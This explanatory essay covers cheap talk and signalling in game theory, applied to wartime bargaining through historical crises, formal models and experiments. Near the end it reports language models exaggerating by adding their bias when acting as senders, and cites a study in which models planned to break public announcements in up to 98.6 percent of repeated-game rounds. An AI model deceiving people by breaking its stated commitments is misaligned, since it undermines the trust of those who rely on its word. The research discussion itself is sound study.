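# When cheap talk about capability and resolve can still be informative

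## What cheap talk is, and why claims of strength are doubted

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff, binds nobody and contains nothing the listener can check. Most of what people tell each other is probably cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk*, a survey for economists, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two opposite views held in their field. Some economists dismissed cheap talk because a speaker who loses nothing by lying has no incentive to tell the truth. Others assumed that people who can talk will reach an efficient outcome by talking.

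Cheap talk is hardest to trust between adversaries, because each side knows things about its own strength and will that the other does not, and each would usually like the other to overrate it. Yet diplomats talk to their adversaries constantly and seem to learn from it. Trager (2016) reports in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace* that about half of the inferences British foreign-policy officials drew in their papers between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. Not all of that was cheap talk, but officials would have had little reason to draw so many inferences from these encounters if words between rivals were worthless.

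### A crisis with one speaker and one listener

Suppose a challenger wants a border valley that a defender holds, and must decide whether to send in troops. Before the challenger decides, the defender says, "I will fight, and I would win." Game theorists call the defender the *sender*, who has private information and speaks, and the challenger the *receiver*, who listens and then acts. The receiver is trying to learn a private fact about the sender, called the sender's *type*.

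The defender's claim "I would win" is about *capability*, meaning what a party could achieve in a fight, which analysts often summarise as its chance of winning. Its claim "I will fight" is about *resolve*, meaning how much loss and risk a party would bear over the issue in dispute. Suppose the valley is worth 30 to either side. A defender with an even chance of winning and expected war losses of 10 would expect 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 from fighting. Handing the valley over would bring it nothing, so it fights. If its public would punish it for casualties heavily enough to raise those losses to 25, it would expect −10 with the same army and give way for lack of resolve. If the losses were only 10 but it had one chance in five of winning, it would expect −4 and give way for lack of capability.

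The example needs only two types of defender. A strong defender fights when the troops arrive, and a weak one gives way. Weak defenders may lack the will or the army, but they count as one type because they behave the same way. When a weak defender says "I will fight", it is making a *bluff*, a threat it does not intend to carry out.

| | Challenger backs off | Challenger presses |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defender | Defender 30, challenger 0 | War: defender 5, challenger −20 |
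| Weak defender | Defender 30, challenger 0 | Defender gives way: defender 0, challenger 30 |

If *q* is the chance that the defender would fight, the challenger gains 30(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 30 − 50*q*, on average by pressing. This falls to zero when *q* reaches 0.6, so the challenger backs off if it puts the chance of a fight at 60 percent or more, and presses otherwise. If half of all defenders in this position are strong and the challenger knows it, then without any talk it presses, expecting an average gain of 5, and half the time it gets a war.

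An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky 2024), a lecture for economics students at MIT, states this as three conditions. In the valley, the first is that each type of defender sends the message that brings it the best response. The second is that the challenger does what is best for it given what it believes after each message. The third is that the challenger forms those beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the proportions of strong and weak defenders who send the message it has heard.

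### What separates talk from costly signals and from proof

A *costly signal* is an act or message whose direct cost to the sender helps make it believable. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes the standard example, Michael Spence's model of education. An employer can see a worker's degree but not her ability. Able workers find a degree easier to earn, so they are willing to go further in their studies than less able workers would, and the employer can infer ability from the degree.

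The defender's equivalent is to mobilise its army, but expense alone would not make that convincing. In the valley example, a weak defender gains 30 when the challenger backs off, because it would otherwise lose the valley. A strong defender gains only 25, because it would otherwise fight a war worth 5 to it. Both would pay a flat fee of 10 for the right to threaten, and a fee of 30, high enough to deter the weak defender, would also deter the strong one. To be convincing, a signal must burden a lying sender more than an honest one. Mobilisation can do this because it raises the risk of war, which a strong defender fears less.

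Trager gives a simple test for telling costly signals from cheap talk. A signal that costs $100 to send is a costly signal. If it is free to send but leads someone else to take $100 from the sender, it is still cheap talk, because the loss comes from the listener's reaction.

In *verifiable disclosure*, by contrast, the sender can withhold information but cannot fake it. Sobel gives the example of a pianist who, with a piano in the room, can prove that she plays at least this well by playing. She cannot prove that she plays no better, since the listener may suspect her of holding back. Similarly, a defender might show its arsenal to the challenger's officers. A defender without 300 tanks could still claim to have them, but could not show them to the officers.

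When defenders can prove their strength by letting a visiting officer count their forces, and all of them want to look strong, they tend to reveal it voluntarily. The strongest defender opens its gates first. Those that keep their gates shut are then weaker on average, so the strongest of them also gains by opening. This continues until a closed gate identifies a defender as the weakest. Inspection does not help much with resolve, because an officer cannot measure it.

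Lying is often possible but not free of consequences for the liar. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies senders who can lie but are worse off for it, and more so for bigger lies. He names three reasons: the sender may be penalized if somebody checks later, as with a tax audit; faking evidence takes work, as when a manager falsifies the accounts; and people may simply dislike lying, for which he cites laboratory evidence. The second reason also applies to a defender that sets out dummy guns, since it has to pay for the timber.

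In Kartik's model almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver discounts what it hears by the right amount. The exaggeration therefore deceives nobody, but a sender who told the truth would be underrated, because the receiver would discount that claim too. Messages approach the truth as the cost of lying grows without limit. As the cost falls towards zero, claims become more exaggerated and more types of sender make the same highest claims. In pure cheap talk, the cost is zero.

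### Why parties who would both gain from peace misstate their strength

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so they have a strong common interest in finding out who would win and settling accordingly. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the puzzle of why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose two people can either agree on a split of $100 or fight for all of it, with even chances and at a cost of $20 each. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both gain from any peaceful division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists whenever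 war is costly, neither side is fond of gambling, and the prize is divisible.

Private information can hide a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. If both were sure of winning, each would hold out for $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy them. But rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so such a disagreement means that each knows something the other does not, and both could gain by pooling what they know. A state that is unsure of its rival's resolve could also ask. Fearon wants to know why the German government in 1914 could not ask the British and Russian governments what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and believe the answer.

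His explanation is that states want a good bargain as well as peace. In his model, side A makes a demand that side B must either accept or fight over. An illustration with invented figures keeps the $100, the even chances and A's war cost of $20, but now only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40.

A can demand $50 and have peace for certain, because even a B that could fight for free would get no more than $50 by fighting. If A demands $60, B keeps $40 and will fight if its costs are below $10, which has a one-in-four chance. A then gets $60 three times in four and the $30 value of a war the fourth time, an average of $52.50. Demanding $70 would double the risk of war and lower the average to $50. A's best choice is therefore to demand $60, knowingly accepting a one-in-four risk of a war that both sides would like to avoid.

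Suppose B speaks first and says "war would cost me almost nothing." If A responded by lowering its demand to $50, every B would say this whatever its actual costs, since every B would rather keep $50 than $40. A would learn nothing and go back to demanding $60. More generally, Fearon proves that as long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the overall risk of war is the same as without the announcement. He conjectures, but could not prove, that communication would fail even if A did choose at random.

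States may have reasons to understate their strength and resolve as well as to exaggerate them. A state may conceal its strength to keep the advantage of surprise, or conceal its readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. Trager cites the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a prince should threaten just before he strikes, to leave the victim no time to find allies. A listener therefore cannot protect itself by discounting every claim by a fixed amount.

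Both incentives were at work in July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly Germany stood behind Austria, because he feared losing support at home and in Britain if Germany looked like the aggressor. He pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when retreat had become much harder.

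Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show why claims about capability are doubted. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew what a decade of reform had done for its largely untested army. Telling the Russians that Japan was stronger than they thought would have been useless, since they had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

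Fearon acknowledges that the evidence is weaker for capability than for resolve. If private knowledge of military strength often mattered, leaders facing a stubborn opponent would sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no international crisis in which this had clearly happened, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's resolve.

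Secret strength is a greater obstacle to peace than secret resolve. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of the formal work, finds that secret resolve need not lead to war. If both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first, an impartial mediator can propose a division in proportion to military strength. Both sides will accept, however resolved they are, because war would bring them the same share on average, with losses from fighting on top. When strength is secret, nobody knows what division would be proportional. A strong side will accept only a large share, and a weak side will claim to be strong to get it, unless that share comes with a risk of war that the weak side is unwilling to run. No bargaining procedure can therefore guarantee peace when strength is secret, even if both sides could sign a binding treaty.

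### The case for silence, premise by premise

Why, then, should the challenger in the valley pay any attention to "I will fight"? The case for ignoring it rests on five premises.

Talk is cheap when sending a message does not directly affect anyone's payoff. A weak defender can therefore say exactly what a strong one says without any direct loss. Farrell and Rabin caution that cheap talk still affects payoffs a great deal once people respond to it. For example, if the challenger believes a bluff, the defender keeps a valley.

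The challenger cannot check the defender's claims of strength. Sending in troops would reveal whether the defender fights, but by then the challenger has already made the decision that the claims were meant to inform.

Every type gains if the challenger thinks it stronger. This premise does most of the work, and the numbers show how. Suppose that the challenger did believe "I will fight" and backed off on hearing it. All strong defenders would say it. If no weak defender did, the words would mean a fight for certain. If a fraction *w* of the weak defenders said it too, the chance of a fight after hearing the words would be

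0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*w*) = 1 / (1 + *w*).

The challenger keeps backing off as long as this is at least 0.6, which holds until *w* passes two thirds. Two in three weak defenders could therefore bluff and the threat would still work. But the remaining third have no reason to hold back, since each is giving up a valley worth 30 that it could keep just by bluffing. So they bluff too, *w* rises to 1, the estimate returns to 50 percent, and the challenger presses as it would have if nobody had spoken.

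Sobel states the argument generally. Suppose all types of sender rank the receiver's actions the same way. If two messages led to different actions, every type would send the message that led to the action they all prefer. Leaving aside senders who are indifferent, the receiver must then take the same action whatever it hears. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a job applicant, Sally. A firm wants to put her in a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she is not. If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the firm can learn nothing by asking her.

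The challenger's beliefs may still move a little. Suppose that four in five weak defenders say "I will fight" and the fifth keeps quiet. The challenger then puts the chance that the defender is strong at about 56 percent after hearing the threat and at zero after silence. Both figures are below 60 percent, so it presses either way, and a weak defender has no reason to prefer speech to silence. This is an equilibrium, and Fearon notes that his own model allows for something like it. The challenger has learned something, but this changes neither what anyone does nor the overall risk of war.

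The parties meet only once, so there is no later crisis in which the challenger might remember a lie. A weak defender would lose the valley if it didn't bluff, so bluffing might save the valley and can't leave the defender worse off.

The valley is the only issue, so a weak defender wants to say the same things as a strong one. The defender cannot, for instance, make itself more believable on one point by conceding another. There is also only one audience, so the defender doesn't risk a bad reaction from anyone else when it boasts.

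If all five premises hold, the conclusion is hard to reject, and it applies to honest defenders as much as to liars. The strong defender in the valley is telling the truth but has to fight anyway. The challenger loses 20 in the war, and the defender ends up 25 worse off than if the challenger had believed it.

### Babbling is always possible

Removing a premise makes informative talk possible but does not guarantee it, because every cheap-talk game also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

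Suppose the challenger ignores whatever the defender says and acts on what it knew beforehand, which in the valley means pressing. The defender then gains nothing by choosing one message over another, so it may as well say the same thing whether it is strong or weak. Its words are then unrelated to its strength, so the challenger is right to ignore them. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, and the challenger's beliefs are consistent with how the defender behaves.

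This construction works even when the two parties want exactly the same thing. In one version of Farrell and Rabin's hiring story, Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if she is able and overwhelmed in the demanding one if she is not, so she and the firm always agree on where she belongs. She can tell the firm her ability, in plain words or in any code the firm knows. Yet it is still an equilibrium for the firm to ignore everything she says and for her to say things unrelated to her ability.

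Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd, and they are surely right about Sally. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Sally's only reason is that what she says is true. In the valley, a weak defender would also want to be believed, because it would like to keep its valley, so it is sensible for the challenger to ignore the claim. The two cases can look the same from outside, with one party talking and the other taking no notice, but incentives make the words empty in the valley, while only a strange convention does so in Sally's case.

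Game theorists can show that talk must fail in a given situation, but they cannot show from rationality alone that it must succeed. They can show only that an *informative equilibrium*, one in which messages change the receiver's beliefs and actions, exists alongside the babbling one. With costly signals, theorists can often narrow the field further by asking which type of sender would gain most from a signal that nobody is expected to send. Sobel explains why this doesn't help with cheap talk. Because words are free, senders can spread their messages over every available phrase, treating many as synonyms, which leaves no unexpected message to reason about. Choosing between the equilibria therefore requires something else, such as the ordinary meaning of language or the history between the parties.

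### Which premises can fail

Talk is cheap when messages are free and the listener cannot check them. A defender who mobilises or opens its arsenal to inspection is no longer relying on words alone. The premise that lies are free is not quite true of people, however. Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining experiment in which subjects who could talk captured more of the gains from trade than theory allows for selfish players with private information. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. It is unclear how far one should count on such honesty from a government with a valley at stake.

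The premise that all types want the same response fails more often than it may seem. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) showed that a sender whose wishes are close enough to the receiver's can credibly reveal the interval in which the truth lies, though not the exact truth. A defender may also have reason to fear being believed. Trager argues that states adjust their wider policy to what they think others intend, so a threat the other side believes can damage relations well beyond the dispute over the valley. A defender who cares little about the valley may prefer not to risk that damage.

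Parties to a dispute often meet again, and Fearon concedes in a footnote that his result changes if similar crises recur often enough to support a reputation. Sartori's model of repeated crises, which Trager summarises, builds on this point. In the model, a state that has not been caught bluffing can still make others believe it in the next crisis, so it has something to lose by lying now.

Most disputes involve more than one issue. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who only wants to make a sale. She cannot credibly praise either product alone, but she can credibly say which is better, since she does not mind which one the buyer takes. This raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is, because even the slightest preference for selling one of the products might determine what she says.

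Third parties may be listening too. An ally sure of the defender's support may provoke the war the defender hopes to avoid, so the defender has a reason not to sound too certain that it will fight.

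## How partly shared interests make rough messages believable

Talk fails in the valley because weak and strong defenders want the same response from the challenger. Crawford and Sobel studied a milder conflict of interest, in which every sender wants the receiver to overestimate the truth, but only by a limited amount. In that case the receiver can believe rough messages, though not exact ones.

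### The model

The sender knows a number *s*, the *state*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only the range. The sender sends a free message, and the receiver then chooses an action *a*, also between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the state and loses (*a* − *s*)². The sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed amount *b*, called the sender's *bias*, and loses (*a* − *s* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*.

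Because the losses are squared, a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. The receiver therefore does best by choosing the average of the states it still considers possible. If it knows only that the state lies in a certain interval, it chooses the midpoint.

Suppose the sender's bias is 0.12 and the true state is 0.20, so the sender wants an action of 0.32. If the receiver took exact numbers at face value, the sender would report 0.32, and senders in other states would also add 0.12. The receiver would then be wrong to believe the numbers. Exact claims aren't credible because a small lie would shift the action by the small amount the sender wants.

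Rough messages prevent the sender from shifting the receiver's response slightly. Suppose the sender can say only "low" or "high", and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63, respectively. The sender at 0.20 still wants 0.32. The response to "low" is 0.19 below that and the response to "high" is 0.31 above it, so the sender truthfully says "low". A sender at 0.30 wants 0.42, which is closer to 0.63, so it says "high".

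### Where the line between "low" and "high" must fall

The dividing line between "low" and "high" is stable at 0.26. The receiver then responds to the two messages with 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it is indifferent between the messages, and no other sender wants to switch. A line at 0.5 would not be stable. The receiver would respond with 0.25 and 0.75, and a sender at 0.45, which wants 0.57, would say "high" because 0.75 is closer. So would every other sender above 0.38. Once the receiver learned to read "low" as below 0.38, it would respond with 0.19 or 0.69, and every sender above 0.32 would say "high". The line would keep moving down in smaller and smaller steps, next to 0.29, until it settled at 0.26.

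The indifference of the sender on the line gives the general rule. Let a line fall at *t*, with an interval of length *L* below it and an interval of length *U* above it. The receiver responds with the midpoints, *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *U*/2. The sender at *t* wants *t* + *b*, which must lie halfway between the two responses:

*t* + *b* = *t* + (*U* − *L*)/4, so *U* = *L* + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to

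*NL* + 4*b*(1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1)) = *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

The lowest interval must have some length, so *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals need a bias below 1/4, three need a bias below 1/12, and four need a bias below 1/24. With a bias of 0.12, the upper of two intervals must be 0.48 longer than the lower, so the lower is 0.26 long and the upper is 0.74. Three intervals don't fit, because 2*bN*(*N* − 1) would be 1.44.

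Economists call such an outcome a *partition equilibrium*, in which the sender reveals only the interval where the truth lies. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the finest partition for several values of the bias. The last row of the table follows from the same formula.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Dividing lines | Receiver's expected loss |
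|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

An interval of length *L* adds *L*³/12 to the receiver's expected loss. Without any information, the loss is 1/12, or 0.083. When the bias is 0.12, a single believable message cuts the loss by more than half, to (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or 0.035.

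The intervals are narrower at the bottom of the range than at the top because the sender's bias is upward. Admissions are therefore more precise than boasts. A receiver who hears "low" can narrow the state to about a quarter of the range, while "high" still leaves about three quarters.

Information fades out gradually as the bias approaches 0.25. At 0.24, the sender can still credibly say "low", but only if the state is below 0.02, and the receiver's expected loss is 0.078. At 0.25, the sender with the lowest possible state wants an action of 0.25. Admitting its position would lead to an action of 0, and keeping quiet would lead to one of about 0.5. These are equally far from what it wants, so it gains nothing by admitting its position. If the bias is any larger, even this sender prefers to be taken for average, and the only equilibrium is babbling. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk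 Games* (2025) applies the same thresholds to talk in front of witnesses. In its model, witnesses can increase the effective bias, which reduces the number of intervals possible.

Wolitzky presents the proof that every equilibrium of this game divides senders into intervals. For any two actions that the receiver sometimes chooses, some sender is indifferent between them. Senders below that one prefer the lower action, and senders above it prefer the higher one. For the indifferent sender, the receiver's and sender's ideal actions must both lie between the two chosen actions. These ideals are *b* apart, so the chosen actions must be at least *b* apart, and only a limited number fit between 0 and 1.

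Both parties gain from a finer partition. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's expected loss falls from 0.098 under babbling to 0.050 with two messages. If the sender could commit in advance to telling the exact truth, its expected loss would be only 0.014. Cheap talk doesn't allow that commitment, so the sender's temptation to exaggerate leaves it worse off, even though it never fools a rational receiver on average.

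Babbling remains an equilibrium at every level of bias, but Wolitzky reports an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the finest partition instead. Everyone knows that the sender would like to push the action up, so a sender at the bottom should be able to convince the receiver by confessing that it is there. With a bias of 0.12, the lowest sender wants an action of 0.12. Under babbling it gets 0.5 and would rather confess and get 0, so babbling is not stable if the receiver would believe the confession. In the two-message equilibrium it gets 0.13, which is almost what it wants, so it has no reason to confess.

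### Does a chance of winning fit the model?

In the valley example, the state is the defender's chance of winning, and the action is the share of the valley that the challenger leaves to the defender. Suppose the challenger does best when that share matches the defender's chance of winning. If it leaves much less, the defender fights, and both suffer losses in a war neither wanted. If it leaves more, it gives up land it could have kept. The challenger therefore fits the role of the model's receiver reasonably well.

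The defender fits the role of sender poorly. It also wants to avoid the war, so it dislikes a share far below its strength, but the model requires it to dislike a share far above its strength too. A defender with a 20 percent chance of winning would have to prefer 32 percent of the valley to 63 percent, and 63 percent to the whole. A defender that only wants land would prefer the whole valley. Its bias is the entire distance from its true strength to 1, and every type of defender wants the same response, as in Fearon's model.

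A shared interest in avoiding war is therefore not enough to make claims of strength or resolve informative. It gives the defender a reason to correct an underestimate of either, but not an overestimate.

The sender's loss, −(*a* − *s* − *b*)², expands to 2(*s* + *b*)*a* − *a*² plus a term that the receiver's action does not affect. The first part is the sender's gain from being treated as stronger, which is larger for a sender that really is strong. The second part is a burden that comes with such treatment and grows at an increasing rate. The model therefore applies only if a defender suffers when the challenger overrates it too much, and a weak defender reaches that point sooner than a strong one. The challenger must also know roughly how far the defender would like to exaggerate, and that distance must be less than a quarter of the range of uncertainty.

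A burden that is the same for every defender would give none of them a particular reason to tell the truth. Suppose every defender, whatever its strength, most wanted the challenger to rate it at 0.7. "Below 0.9" and "above 0.9" could still be the two messages of an equilibrium, since the challenger would respond with ratings of 0.45 and 0.95, which are equally far from 0.7. But every defender would then be indifferent between the two messages.

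Partly shared interests are easier to find within one side than between two. Davis's preliminary draft *War as an Internal Information Problem* (2021) models an intelligence agency that knows whether its country's capability is high, medium or low and advises a leader who does not. The agency values victory more than the leader does. If capability is low, the country would certainly lose a war, so the agency wants peace as much as the leader does and tells the truth. If capability is medium, the agency prefers war to the settlement the leader would reach if she knew the truth, so it reports "high". The leader can therefore trust a report of low capability but cannot tell medium from high. If high capability is likely enough, she bargains as though capability were high, and war follows whenever it is only medium, even though the rival country in the model knows everything.

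Between adversaries, the most plausible burden is that a frightened rival will arm against the sender. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) models this problem with China's 1950 intervention in Korea in mind. Chinese leaders wanted to keep American forces out of North Korea, yet they moved more than 300,000 troops there in secret, over mountain roads, hiding men and equipment by day. In late November, American commanders believed they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" and launched an offensive, which a mass counter-attack defeated. An open deployment might have deterred the Americans, but it would also have exposed the troops to air attack and given the United States a reason to send more forces.

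China did have something to lose from looking strong, but this does not make rough claims of strength believable. In Slantchev's model, a strong state sometimes makes the same modest demand as a weak one, accepting a worse bargain in return for surprise if war comes. Admissions of weakness are informative in the Crawford-Sobel model because the receiver knows that the sender would never understate its strength. If strong states may feign weakness, a modest statement is no longer strong evidence of weakness.

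The model suits statements about aims better than statements about strength. *Cheap Talk Causes Peace* (Spaniel 2016) gives the example of Russia's intentions in Ukraine as they looked at the time. Russia might have wanted to expand, or it might have wanted only moderate influence, because too much control would cost it too much in subsidies. If it wanted only moderate influence, it would not gain by convincing the United States that it wanted everything. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (Bils and Spaniel 2017) presents the argument formally, replacing uncertainty about the chance of victory or the costs of fighting with uncertainty about the policy a state prefers. It finds that talk beforehand can then bring about peace.

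Trager is also cautious about applying the framework to crises. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, he calls modified versions of it suggestive but not directly relevant to crisis bargaining, and he builds a separate model for crises. His caution seems right when a state simply claims to be militarily strong and its rival will concede more the more it believes the claim.

### People reveal more than they should

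Experiments give some support to the theory, but people still send informative messages when their interests are too far apart for any informative equilibrium to exist. Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006) ran a simplified version of the model with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*.

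In each round, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a number to the receiver, who then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded it by a known amount, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 depending on the round. No two students played together more than once, so nobody had a reputation to protect with their partner.

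With a bias of 0.5, telling the exact truth is an equilibrium because the secret numbers are two apart. A sender with a 5 would like an action of 5.5, but if it said "7" and the receiver believed it, the action would be 1.5 too high. With a bias of 4, which is half the distance between the lowest and highest numbers, the only equilibrium is babbling.

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But except at the smallest bias, they contained more information than the most informative equilibrium allows. At a bias of 2, the correlation between the secret number and the message was 0.73, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.50. At a bias of 4, it was 0.39 instead of the predicted zero.

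Much of the information that reached receivers came through crude exaggeration. At the largest bias, senders said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the secret number then averaged about 6. When they said "1", it averaged 2.9. Of the 80 senders who said "5", 35 actually had a 1 and had apparently added 4. As a result, the secret number averaged slightly lower after a "5" than after a "3".

However, informative messages from a badly biased sender can leave a trusting receiver worse off than no messages. At the largest bias, receivers earned an average of 65.8 points a round, but would have earned about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. The messages contained useful information, but after every message except "1", receivers chose higher actions on average than the secret numbers justified. This benefited the senders, who earned 36.9 points instead of the 29.5 they would have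 earned under babbling.

Even after 31 rounds at the largest bias, one group had not moved clearly towards the equilibrium. The receivers also did not seem to be deferring to an expert, because they behaved much the same when they knew that the sender's information was sometimes wrong. Cai and Wang explain the pattern by how many steps ahead people think. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe them. More calculating senders name the action they want, expecting to be believed, and more calculating receivers subtract the bias. About three quarters of the students fitted one of the types in this scheme.

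Lafky, Lai and Lim explain why messages remain informative when people reason this way. The reasoning starts from an honest sender, and each further step of calculation removes only some of the honesty. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour in Taiwan, so it is not limited to Californian students.

This extra information may not last when senders compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders address one receiver, who did not know exactly what either sender wanted. The senders exaggerated from the start, and did so more over time, until communication broke down. Rivals in a crisis seldom know the size of each other's bias, so this experiment may be a better guide to their behaviour than one that announces the biases.

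### Language models add their bias to the truth

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender. Each time, the model saw the state to six decimal places, the size of the bias and the payoff rules, and wrote one short message. The whole study collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program that learned how a model's own messages related to the true state, and then estimated the state from each message.

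The researchers measured how much each message revealed on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (complete disclosure). The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4 percent of its messages.

| Bias | Information in the finest equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
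| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the finest equilibrium allows, and the gap was widest where the bias was largest. A model typically reported the state plus its bias rather than the state itself, so with a state of 0.20 and a bias of 0.12 it would write "0.32". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. It made almost no difference whether a model was told to maximise its own payoff or to be honest.

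If a sender always adds 0.12, a receiver that knows the bias can subtract 0.12 from "0.32" and recover 0.20. But this cannot be an equilibrium, because a sender that expects the subtraction gains by adding 0.24 instead. It would say "0.44", and the receiver would subtract 0.12 and choose 0.32, which is what the sender wants. The receiver would then have to subtract 0.24, the sender would add 0.36, and so on without end. Kartik's senders also exaggerate, but his model limits them with a growing penalty for lying, and here there is no penalty. The language models behaved like Cai and Wang's more calculating senders, who name the action they want without reasoning any further.

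The models had no reason to exaggerate more in this test, because the receiving program learned each model's habit and corrected for it. A model that always added 0.24 would have gained nothing over one that added 0.12. A sender does best against such a receiver by revealing everything. With a bias of 0.12, it then loses 0.0144 on average, while a sender that reported only which of the equilibrium's two intervals contained the true value would lose 0.0496, more than three times as much. The models' openness is therefore weak evidence of honesty.

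The researchers also tested whether the models could play the equilibrium by telling them how many intervals the finest partition had and counting how often a message named one of the correct intervals. Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The four non-reasoning models almost never did. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the boundaries of all seven intervals correctly to six decimal places.

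It is less clear that the reasoning models calculated the intervals, because the formula is standard and very likely appears in their training data. In a further test, the researchers told the models there were two more intervals than can exist. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a correct interval in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, while the other models almost never did. GPT-5.5 often produced only labels such as "Interval 9" to fit the number it had been given, so it may have either calculated or recalled the intervals when the number was right.

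The first analysis missed this ability because the receiving program could not handle a mixture of labels, intervals and single numbers. It classed GPT-5.5 as a sender with only two intervals when the model's messages used seven. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages themselves, and they corrected the program. The counts of correct intervals do not depend on that program.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to adversaries. Every bias in the experiment was 0.12 or less, so the sender and the receiver always had enough in common for an informative equilibrium. No model played a defender that gains from every increase in the challenger's estimate, and none faced a receiver that could be fooled. Each message was also sent in isolation, with no earlier lie to remember or later crisis to prepare for. Behaviour can vary greatly with the setting. *When Agents Lie* (2026),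 a study of repeated games, found that the rate at which the same model planned to break its public announcements ranged from zero in one game to 98.6 percent in another.

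## Threats and demands that cost the sender something if believed

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately and delicately that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Sending this reply took no real effort and did not commit Germany to fight. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, his government dropped the idea of declaring war on Austria because of this warning from the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck.

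*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) explains the episode by what Germany stood to lose if Russia believed Germany. France had been Germany's arch rival since their war six years earlier, and a frustrated Russia might ally with France. Germany and Russia both understood this. Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria, so Russia could infer that Germany cared a good deal.

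The argument that cheap talk is uninformative assumes that every sender gains when the receiver thinks it more resolved. That assumption was false in 1876, because Russia's belief in German resolve endangered Germany.

### A threat that a weak defender would not make

The valley example can show how such a danger separates strong defenders from weak ones. As before, the defender gets 30 if the challenger backs off. A strong defender expects 5 from a war. A weak one has the same army but would suffer losses of 25 instead of 10, so it gives way when the troops arrive and gets 0.

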